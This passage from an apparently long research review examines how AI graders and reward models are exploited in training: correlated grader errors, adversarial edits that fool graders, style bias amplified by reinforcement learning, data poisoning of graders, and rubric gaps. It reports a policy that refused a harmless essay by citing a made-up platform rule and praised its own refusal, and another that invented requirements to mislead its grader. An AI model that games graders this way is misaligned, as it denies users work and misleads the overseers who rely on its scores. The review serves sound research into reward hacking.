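Wrong reference labels could explain some of the correlation between the strong graders. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three graders each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Each would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because all three usually disagree with the label where it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the result for the ten small graders, but those graders already disagreed with the labels on more than a third of pairs, so a few more wrong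 labels would make little difference.

Graders still share errors when the labels are better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. Some items were ambiguous, so the majority human label is not always a clear standard, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders.

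Neither study supports the idea that different companies' models make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Choosing the best model from each family reduced the effective number of graders to 1.9. Asking the graders to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

Mixing strong and weak graders helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But a weak grader can make different mistakes simply because it makes many more of them, and the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

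Kohli compared the nine-model panel with its best member. On the main set, the panel scored 72.0% and the best model 71.8%. On two other sets, the panel trailed by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Without correct labels, a developer can't find out which model is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that a panel of small, varied models outperformed a single large grader. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because the earlier comparison was with the average grader, not the best.

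### Why agreement says little once a search begins

All these correlations were measured on ordinary answers, but optimisation moves a model away from such answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes every grader on a panel overrate it. A test on 400 random answers has a 67% chance of containing none with the feature, in which case the graders' agreement would be the same as if they didn't share the weakness. A training run that samples 20,000 answers will include about 20 with the feature, and it will reinforce them because they score highly.

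Highly correlated errors on ordinary answers do not necessarily help an adversarial search. Graders may fail together because some questions are hard, and a change of tone or layout may not exploit that shared difficulty. Correlated errors help the search when an edit that raises one grader's score also raises the others'.

Yang and colleagues used BITE to test whether graders share their errors. They took the edited answers that had succeeded against one of their five graders, submitted them to the other four, and counted how many succeeded again. Transfer was low between most graders, which suggests that BITE mainly found weaknesses specific to the grader it was attacking.

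The low transfer rate is partly a result of how the test selected answers. The researchers kept only the edited answers that succeeded against the original grader, so the success rate against that grader was 100% by construction, and some of those successes were probably lucky. The right comparison is the success rate when the original grader scores the same answers again.

The low transfer also comes from how BITE searches and is not a general property of graders. Kaneko's rewritten papers kept much of their score gains with graders the search had not used, and a policy trained for many steps can learn patterns that fool several graders. BITE received grades from only one model, so its search did not favour edits that also worked on others. A search that receives a panel's majority verdict will instead keep the edits that work on most of the panel.

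Answers optimised against Qwen3-235B often fooled other graders, but answers optimised against the others seldom fooled Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to fool with answers optimised against another grader. Yang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because developers train other models on Qwen's outputs, so those models inherit its preferences, as the students did in the preference leakage experiments.

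This is a hypothesis, because they had no evidence about which graders had learned from Qwen's data. There are simpler explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may respond more strongly to any edited answer, or the search may have edited answers more heavily when Qwen was the grader.

Building on Li and colleagues' design, researchers could test this directly by training identical copies of one base model as graders, some on Qwen's outputs and some on Llama's, and then running BITE against both teachers. If graders inherit their teachers' errors, answers optimised against Qwen should fool Qwen's students more often than Llama's, and the reverse should hold for answers optimised against Llama. For inheritance to explain the asymmetry, answers optimised against a student must also fool its teacher less often than answers optimised against the teacher fool the student. Varying the share of Qwen's outputs in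 the training data would show whether the effect grows with exposure.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried a similar remedy for reward models before panels of language-model graders became common. They trained several reward models and combined their scores into an ensemble, so that an answer had to do well with more than one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles both during reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several finished answers.

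One study found that optimising against one reward model could raise its score without raising the score from another model trained on the same data. The two models had learned different rules that fitted the same labels, and the policy exploited the rule learned by the model it was trained against. An ensemble of reward models reduces this problem because a policy gains less from exploiting one model's errors.

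Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the randomness of later training on preferences. Both kinds did better than a single reward model. But reward hacking continued even with separate pretraining, because all the members shared some errors that no way of combining their scores could remove.

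Researchers have since tried to build ensembles that need fewer computing resources or have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that give one shared network several output layers, train small add-on modules for each member, or average the members' parameters into a single model. In one comparison it cites, the add-on modules limited reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Such methods can reduce errors that arise by chance in a single training run. But if the preference labels favour responses with a particular fault, every reward model trained on them is likely to learn to favour that fault too.

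## How biased grades become biased preference labels

A preference label records which answer a grader chose but not why. If the grader chose an answer for its bullet points, the label looks the same as if it had chosen the answer for its accuracy, and training treats the two alike. A grader's bias can therefore change how a policy writes even if nobody intends it. The argument for this has five premises:

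1. The grader gives some styles higher grades than others when the meaning is the same.
2. The policy's answers to the same prompt differ in those styles.
3. The labels carry the grader's preference for style along with its judgement of quality.
4. Training makes the styles that the labels favour more common.
5. No independent source of feedback corrects the change.

The argument needs all five, and each of them can fail.

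### Small biases and rare styles

Newer graders may respond only slightly to style, and some of the extra credit they give may be deserved. But even a small bias can matter in training, because of how GRPO scales rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give the usual formula for the advantage, which determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an answer:

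advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers are equally good, but the grader adds a bonus to one because it has headings. The size of the bonus cancels out, so that answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6, whether the bonus is 1 point or 0.1.

Noise in the grades weakens this effect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 raises the advantage by less than 0.2 on average. This push is weak but goes the same way in thousands of groups, while the noise has no consistent direction. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, a smaller bias gives a proportionally smaller push.

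The policy also has to produce the style, because GRPO reinforces only what the policy samples, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out. A style that appears in 5% of answers turns up in about a third of groups of eight, while one that appears in one answer in 10,000 turns up in fewer than one group in 1,000. If every answer in a group receives the same bonus, the bonus has no effect.

Wang and colleagues found that a policy does not always learn to exploit a bias. They tested eight training settings, each with a bonus for one chosen feature, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six. The exceptions were blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and a particular output structure in a healthcare task. The team suspects that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus, and might have done so with longer training.

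A policy probably won't stumble on an odd string that happens to fool its grader, because such strings are rare. It is much more likely to learn to exploit a preference for length, lists, bold text or a cheerful tone, because almost any policy varies in these from one answer to the next.

### How style enters a label

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's reward is the sum of a part for quality and a part for format. The probability that the grader prefers answer A to answer B is then

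P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + s))

where q is how much better A is in quality and s is how much more it gains from style. Suppose A is worse by 0.5, so q is −0.5. If neither answer gains from style, the grader prefers A 38% of the time. If A gains 1.0 from its style, the sum becomes +0.5 and the grader prefers A 62% of the time. In 1,000 such comparisons, about 620 labels favour the worse answer instead of about 380.

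A reward model that fits these labels will score A half a point higher than B. That half point is a full point for style minus half a point for quality, but the labels do not contain this breakdown.

Style has less effect on the label when one answer is clearly better. If A is worse by 2, the same bonus raises its chance of winning from 12% to 27%, so most of the labels are still right. A developer could therefore keep only the pairs with a large gap between the grades, but those grades come from the same biased grader. For example, Zhang and colleagues sample five answers to each prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. If all five are equally good and one gains a point for its list, that answer becomes the chosen one, and the gap makes it look clearly better than the other.

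Asking the grader about specific criteria may help more. GPT-4 labelled the public UltraFeedback dataset by scoring each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in these labels than in datasets that record a general preference, and suggest that the specific criteria are the reason.

### How little biased data it takes

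Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every UltraFeedback answer with the format they were studying, then added a few pairs of their own in which the label favoured an answer with bold text or a list over the same answer without it. They tested the trained reward models on 200 new pairs per format. The answers in each pair differed only in format, so a model with no preference would choose the formatted one 50% of the time.

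| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chooses the list | Chooses the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested alone |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the team removed any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. With only 200 test pairs, differences of three or four points could be due to chance, but the overall rise is far too large to be.

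The small percentages are a little misleading, though. Because the team had removed the formatted answers, the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists or bold text, and all of them favoured the formatted answer. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns a preference that nothing in the data contradicts. Ordinary data would include some pairs in which a worse answer with a list loses, so 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect. But when a biased grader labels the whole dataset, the bias affects far more than 0.7% of the pairs.

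### Attackers and drift

The researchers wrote the biased pairs deliberately, as an attacker might. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker who altered 1% of a grader's training data could triple the score of a model built to exploit the change.

A policy can also drift towards a grader's preferences without an attacker. Every label then accurately records what the grader preferred, so a search for tampered data will find nothing. An attacker can choose a signal that ordinary answers never contain, and deleting the altered records before training removes it. But drift favours features that the policy already produces, which may appear in most of the data. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, they lost 57% of it, and the reward model trained on the rest was worse.

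### How training amplifies a preference

Training usually rewards high grades but penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The standard objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the penalty β sets how much that movement costs. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. For any two answers y and z, this means that

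r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = r(z) − β log[π(z)/π₀(z)]

where r is the reward, π is the probability under the policy and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Rearranging gives

π(y)/π(z) = π₀(y)/π₀(z) × e^((r(y) − r(z))/β)

If answers in a certain style are as good as the others but get b extra points, training multiplies the odds of that style by e^(b/β). Suppose the style appears in 5% of answers before training, which is odds of 1 to 19. With a bias of b = 1 and a penalty of β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the style appears in 28% of answers after training. With a penalty of 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the share is 89%.

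The same formula covers the case from the labelling example, in which the styled answers are worse by 0.5 and so come out only 0.5 ahead:

| Penalty β | Share if the styled answers are equally good | Share if they are worse by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 89% |

At a penalty of 0.2, the shift to worse answers in the favoured style raises the average reward by 0.17 and lowers the average quality by 0.17, so someone watching only the reward would think the answers had improved.

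Training would settle at these shares if it ran to the optimum, but real runs usually stop well before that. The penalty is also hard to compare between projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 for DPO, while the code-generation experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) set it to zero. With no penalty, the formula gives no limit, and only the length of training restricts how far the policy moves. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

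A more serious objection is that training amplifies quality in the same way. If some answers are better by 2 points, their odds rise by a factor of e^(2/β), much more than for a style worth 1 point. So a policy that already writes much better answers some of the time should mostly learn to write those. But Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its content. On a hard question, its answers may all be about equally poor, which leaves the grader mainly style to reward.

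### Labels collected once and grades requested throughout

When a developer collects labels once and then runs DPO, the grader doesn't grade any answers during training. Training can still make lists like those in the labelled answers more common. But if the policy starts to write lists inside lists, they are not graded, so the policy cannot learn that they would score even better.

If the grader scores new answers throughout training, the policy can keep searching for the grader's weaknesses by building on variations that score well, much as BITE builds on successful edits. A trained reward model is an intermediate case. It is trained on labels from one round of grading but scores new answers throughout the run, so the policy can search for the reward model's errors even though the original grader never scores those answers.

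Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of collecting grades from a reward model that favoured bold text and lists, using the same number of requests for each. In the first, the reward model graded answers to 60,000 prompts in a single batch before training. In the second, it graded answers to 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and the latest version of the policy wrote new answers for each round. After one round, this policy used bold text and lists about as often as the single-batch policy, and after the later rounds it used them considerably more. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers throughout training, also led to more formatting than the single batch.

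This suggests that grading fresh answers matters more than the number of grades, but the comparison changed other things too. The team replaced the starting model with the latest policy before each round, so the penalty no longer counted movement from earlier rounds. In the formula, that alone multiplies the odds of a favoured style again each round. With a bias of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, the style would go from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then 96%. The PPO runs also started with a penalty of 0.01, a tenth of the DPO penalty. Some of the extra formatting may therefore come from these weaker limits on the policy's movement rather than from its continued search.

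### Random errors and biases

The case that imperfect rewards are good enough comes mainly from experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward. In some runs, they reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached in uncorrupted runs. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points below the uncorrupted runs. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of almost three points.

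Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, before the algorithm limits large updates. The policy can still learn when p is 20%, because the average update points in the right direction and is 60% as large as the correct one. When p is 50%, the average update is zero.

Bias in the grader can make most labels favour the worse answer. In the labelling example, the grader prefers the worse answer 38% of the time when style plays no part. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels raises this to 43%, so most labels still favour the better answer, and collecting more of them makes that preference clearer. The style bonus instead raises the rate from 38% to 62%, so collecting more labels strengthens the evidence for the worse answer. With 100 such pairs, the majority of labels would favour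 the worse answers about 99% of the time.

Plesner and colleagues state that their random reversals do not represent a grader's persistent blind spots. They also ran a test closer to AI feedback, in which a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 when trained on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's rewards kept rising. This is what reward hacking would look like, but it does not prove that the policy was exploiting the grader, because there was only one run with each grader and the rewards and scores came from different sets of problems.

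Training also tolerates fewer random errors when they affect individual answers, as a grader's noise normally does. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers, rather than whole groups, reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comes from only two runs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic errors on the same arithmetic task, where a program could check every answer. Random errors mostly delayed learning. The team then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and still did most of the sums correctly, but it stopped improving too early. With "python", the policy learned to write something like a program and then give an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6%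 with "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When they had it accept wrong answers on only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the trained policy did worse, probably because the errors now pushed the policy consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

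These triggers were artificial, and real graders have several weaker biases at once. Still, the experiments explain why published findings seem to conflict. Plesner and colleagues' main result is good evidence that training can tolerate random mistakes, but we can infer little from it about a grader that consistently prefers a style. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their survey, although 44 of the 46 policy-training studies they covered used a Qwen model.

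### Whether anything corrects the change

Developers can check a policy using something other than its training grader. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger grader from another model family scores the policy's answers every 20 training steps. If the training grader's scores rise much faster than the stronger grader's, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. The paper acknowledges that the stronger grader can make mistakes, but argues that a fixed bias in either grader shifts that grader's scores by a constant, so it cannot create or hide a widening gap between them.

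A grader that is equally generous to every answer inflates the average score by a constant amount, but a grader that favours a style inflates it more as that style spreads. If the style goes from 5% to 89% of answers and two graders both give it an extra point, both averages rise by 0.84 and the gap between them stays the same. Comparing the two averages therefore reveals only biases that the graders do not share.

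Combining graders has the same limit, and it can also discard useful verdicts. One method in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies groups of graders in rubric-based training, discards the answers on which the graders disagree most. The paper notes that this could remove cases in which one grader correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss.

Feedback that does not depend on a model's opinion is more useful. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker at every second step, training with "python" no longer collapsed or harmed accuracy. But in most of these runs the policy kept writing the trigger word, because it could still get the sum right while doing so.

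No such checker exists for most advice or creative writing. The main independent feedback there comes from people, who share some of the graders' preferences and often see the answers only after the model's release.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a problem that users noticed. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, they complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked into the model's verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not think this was alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

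The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so ChatGPT mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference.

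Some of that preference may have been justified, since a creature metaphor is one way to be playful. But although OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, the creature words also became more common without those instructions during training, by nearly the same proportion.

Part of the explanation may be that a policy's habits spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. Once the words are in the example answers, a model can learn them by imitation, even if no grader still rewards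 them.

The account is good evidence that rewarding one style can produce an unwanted habit, and that the habit can spread. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because the outputs with creature words may have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI does not describe a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward.

It is also unclear whether a language-model grader gave the reward. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal", as does The Decoder's news report on the account, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A separate post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes work with both a trained reward model and a language model that grades with a rubric, so the signal could have come from either. The case supports the claim that training amplifies what a reward favours, but it does not establish bias in a language-model grader.

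OpenAI was slow to correct the habit because it did not show up as a drop in a test score or a jump in a training measurement. In March 2026, the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins.

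## What happens when a model is trained against a grader

OpenAI learned about the goblins from users' complaints rather than from a falling score. Researchers need a second measure of quality, one not used in training, to find the point at which training stops improving a policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for such experiments in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The result was what is called overoptimisation, in which the smaller model's score kept rising while the standard's score peaked and then fell.

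For the simplest method, which samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the gain in true quality roughly followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and the gain is back to zero by d = 10.

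Researchers still look for this divergence between scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes the signal of reward hacking to be a reward model's score that keeps rising while the score on an outside benchmark falls. Wang and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they deliberately added a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. But the test is only as reliable as the outside measure, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

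### Graders that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2022 design to language-model graders. The reference grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 examples. They trained some of these graders to give only a score. They trained others to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning as well, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the reference grader's.

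The team used each grader to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts the graders had not seen in training. The policies eventually got almost the highest possible grades from nearly every training grader, so the training reward could not be used to tell good runs from bad ones.

With non-reasoning graders, the reference grade rose to a peak and then fell, as expected. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall, but every policy was severely hacking its grader by the end. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking.

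When policies were trained against reasoning graders, the reference grade rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The team read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference grader as well, so the rising grade was misleading.

The clearest case is a policy built from Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a made-up platform rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It then marked its response as finished and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 outputs the team inspected used this strategy. A refusal to write a harmless essay is useless to the user, so this is score inflation.

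The grading prompt already contained rules against such tricks, because the team had seen similar behaviour in early experiments. They rewrote the prompt several times and added rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

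A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after a correction for style, almost level with o3 on both. This policy also invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's requirements, which made the competing answer look incomplete.

The table shows how closely each Qwen3 grader agreed with the reference grader before policy training, and what then happened to the policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

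| Training grader | Agreement | Reference grade of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the reference grader | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation of the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

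Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome, since the grader with the highest agreement led to a fall and the one with the lowest did not. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reached a related conclusion about models that check medical claims. Whether a checker gave the policy a usable training signal depended on the distribution of its outputs during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. This makes sense under GRPO, because a checker that gives every answer in a group the same verdict provides no signal for reinforcing one answer over another.

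Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reasoning graders are more effective at producing policies that the reference grader rates highly, but those ratings do not establish that the policies are better. The same caution applies to their finding that graders trained to reason at greater length led to higher reference grades. A policy from early in the run, before the sudden rise, may well be better than the starting model. Human ratings of answers from several points in the run would show where the real improvement ended.

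### Why these patterns transferred

The Llama policy's strategy worked on two graders it had not been trained against, whereas BITE's edits mostly failed on graders other than the one they were optimised against. Several explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

The training graders may have inherited the reference grader's weaknesses when they learned to imitate its reasoning. The table supports this. The 8B grader trained without imitation and the 4B grader trained with it had almost the same agreement with the reference grader, but only the 4B grader led to policies that fooled the reference grader. To test this properly, researchers could train some reasoning graders on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and others on Claude's, then train a policy against each. If weaknesses are inherited, each policy should fool the model its grader learned from more than it fools the other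 model.

Inheritance doesn't directly explain the success against GPT-4.1, which supplied no reasoning for the graders to imitate. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard-V2 also supports Gemini 2.5 as a grader, so regrading the same answers with it would be a quick way to test this.

Whether an attack transfers may depend more on the kind of change it makes than on how the graders are related. BITE mostly adjusts tone and layout, and graders differ in which styles they reward. The Llama policy instead confused the grader about which text was the answer and which was information about the task, a distinction every grader has to make. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the end marker, the self-assessment and the invented rules from the policy's outputs, one at a time, to see which removal stops the transfer. Simple planted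 instructions gained fewer points than BITE did, which is some evidence against the explanation. If confusing the grader is what transfers, doing it well probably takes a lot of optimisation.

The policy got far more optimisation. A run of 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers in each step, uses more than a million grades, while BITE uses 25 for each answer. If the amount of search explains the difference, transfer should increase steadily over the saved versions of the policy. A sudden increase at the same step as the jump in the reference grade would instead suggest that one discovery was responsible.

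Finally, BITE can choose different edits for every answer, so it can exploit a quirk in the grader that affects only one question. A policy has to learn habits that raise its score across many thousands of prompts, and such general habits may be more likely to work on other graders. Researchers could test this by making BITE choose one fixed sequence of edits for all questions. If this explanation is right, the fixed sequence should gain less against the original grader, but a larger share of that gain should carry over to other graders.

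These explanations can all be partly true. Transfer was also less reliable than the Llama results suggest. The policies built from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the starting models.

### Grader errors and missing criteria

When a policy is trained on a rubric, its reward can rise even if its answers don't improve, for two reasons. The grader may wrongly mark an answer as meeting a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A better grader can fix only the first problem.

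In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the grader's effect from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap model, in some runs and gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Since only the grader differed, any gap between the training grader's reward and the panel's came from the graders' judgements, not the rubric.

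Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They calculated the exploitation rate, the weighted share of those new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

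Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority verdict. The two figures have different denominators, but here too the grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to what training would exploit.

The exploitation rate could have risen because real improvements became scarcer, even if exploitation did not speed up. Suppose 100 criteria gain credit in one interval, 39 of them wrongly, and 60 gain credit in a later interval, again 39 of them wrongly. The rate rises from 39% to 65%, but the number of new errors is the same. The other results are better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off.

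On HealthBench, an outside set of medical questions, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The 2022 work would predict this peak and fall. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

To see how the graders went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 wrong credits and grouped the descriptions. The three groups were nearly equal in size. The earlier question about ibuprofen and blood thinners can illustrate them:

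- **Partial matches (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a warning about bleeding and advice to see a doctor, and the grader accepts an answer that has only the warning.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer says to "be careful", and the grader assumes that this means bleeding.
- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The criterion concerns ibuprofen, and the grader accepts a remark about painkillers in general.

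The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions were almost the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from the task of checking a rubric rather than from quirks of one model. That seems plausible, but both training graders and the model that described the errors come from OpenAI, so it would be useful to add a grader from another company.

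The second part of the experiment examined what the rubrics left out. Even after the model was trained with the stronger grader, graders with the rubric preferred its answers, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present. Graders without the rubric found its answers less factually correct, less concise, less relevant and worse overall.

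The scoring formula helps to explain this. Criteria can have positive weights, for things an answer should do, or negative weights, for things it should avoid. In these datasets all the weights were positive, so the reward is simply

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

An answer gets 10 out of 10 under the earlier ibuprofen rubric if it warns about bleeding, sends the person to a doctor or pharmacist and uses plain language. It still gets 10 if it adds the false and dangerous claim that taking ibuprofen with milk removes the risk. Even a perfect grader would give that score, because no criterion mentions the false claim. A policy trained on such rubrics gains by covering every point that might earn credit and loses nothing when some of the extra material is wrong.

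The graders without a rubric could be wrong, since they are also language models and are given no set definition of quality. But the trained model gained on criteria that tend to go with longer answers that make more claims, so a simple preference for length would have led the graders to favour it. The evidence that these criteria caused the decline is only correlational. Repeating the training with negative criteria added to half of the rubrics would test this directly.

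Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about rubrics in *Chasing the Tail*, an earlier paper from the same company, Scale AI. They argue that overoptimisation happens mainly because a reward cannot distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, and they report that rubrics designed to make this distinction substantially reduce overoptimisation. The two results are compatible, because a rubric can make a reward harder to exploit than a single overall score and still omit the fault that training then makes more common.

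### Copying in systems that retrieve documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first finds relevant documents and a model then answers from them. Graders often assess these answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support what the answer claims. Such graders are convenient for training because they don't need a correct answer for comparison. But a passage copied word for word from a document counts as faithful even if it doesn't answer the question.

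*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found that average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 0.51 in the original models to 0.21 in the trained policies. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

Nagori based the rewards in this study on lexical proxies rather than language-model graders. These proxies are simple measures of an answer's wording, such as its overlap with the documents, chosen to stand for the criteria that graders score. The study is therefore strong evidence that training on a proxy for faithfulness can produce worse answers that a faithfulness grader would still rate highly, but it is only indirect evidence about what happens when the grader itself gives the reward.

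The accuracy figures also count only answers that the policy stated itself. A policy that copies a paragraph and never says yes or no gets no credit, even if the paragraph contains the answer. Much of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from policies that stopped answering rather than policies that answered wrongly. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the reader still got the answer, and the harm was mostly unwanted text.

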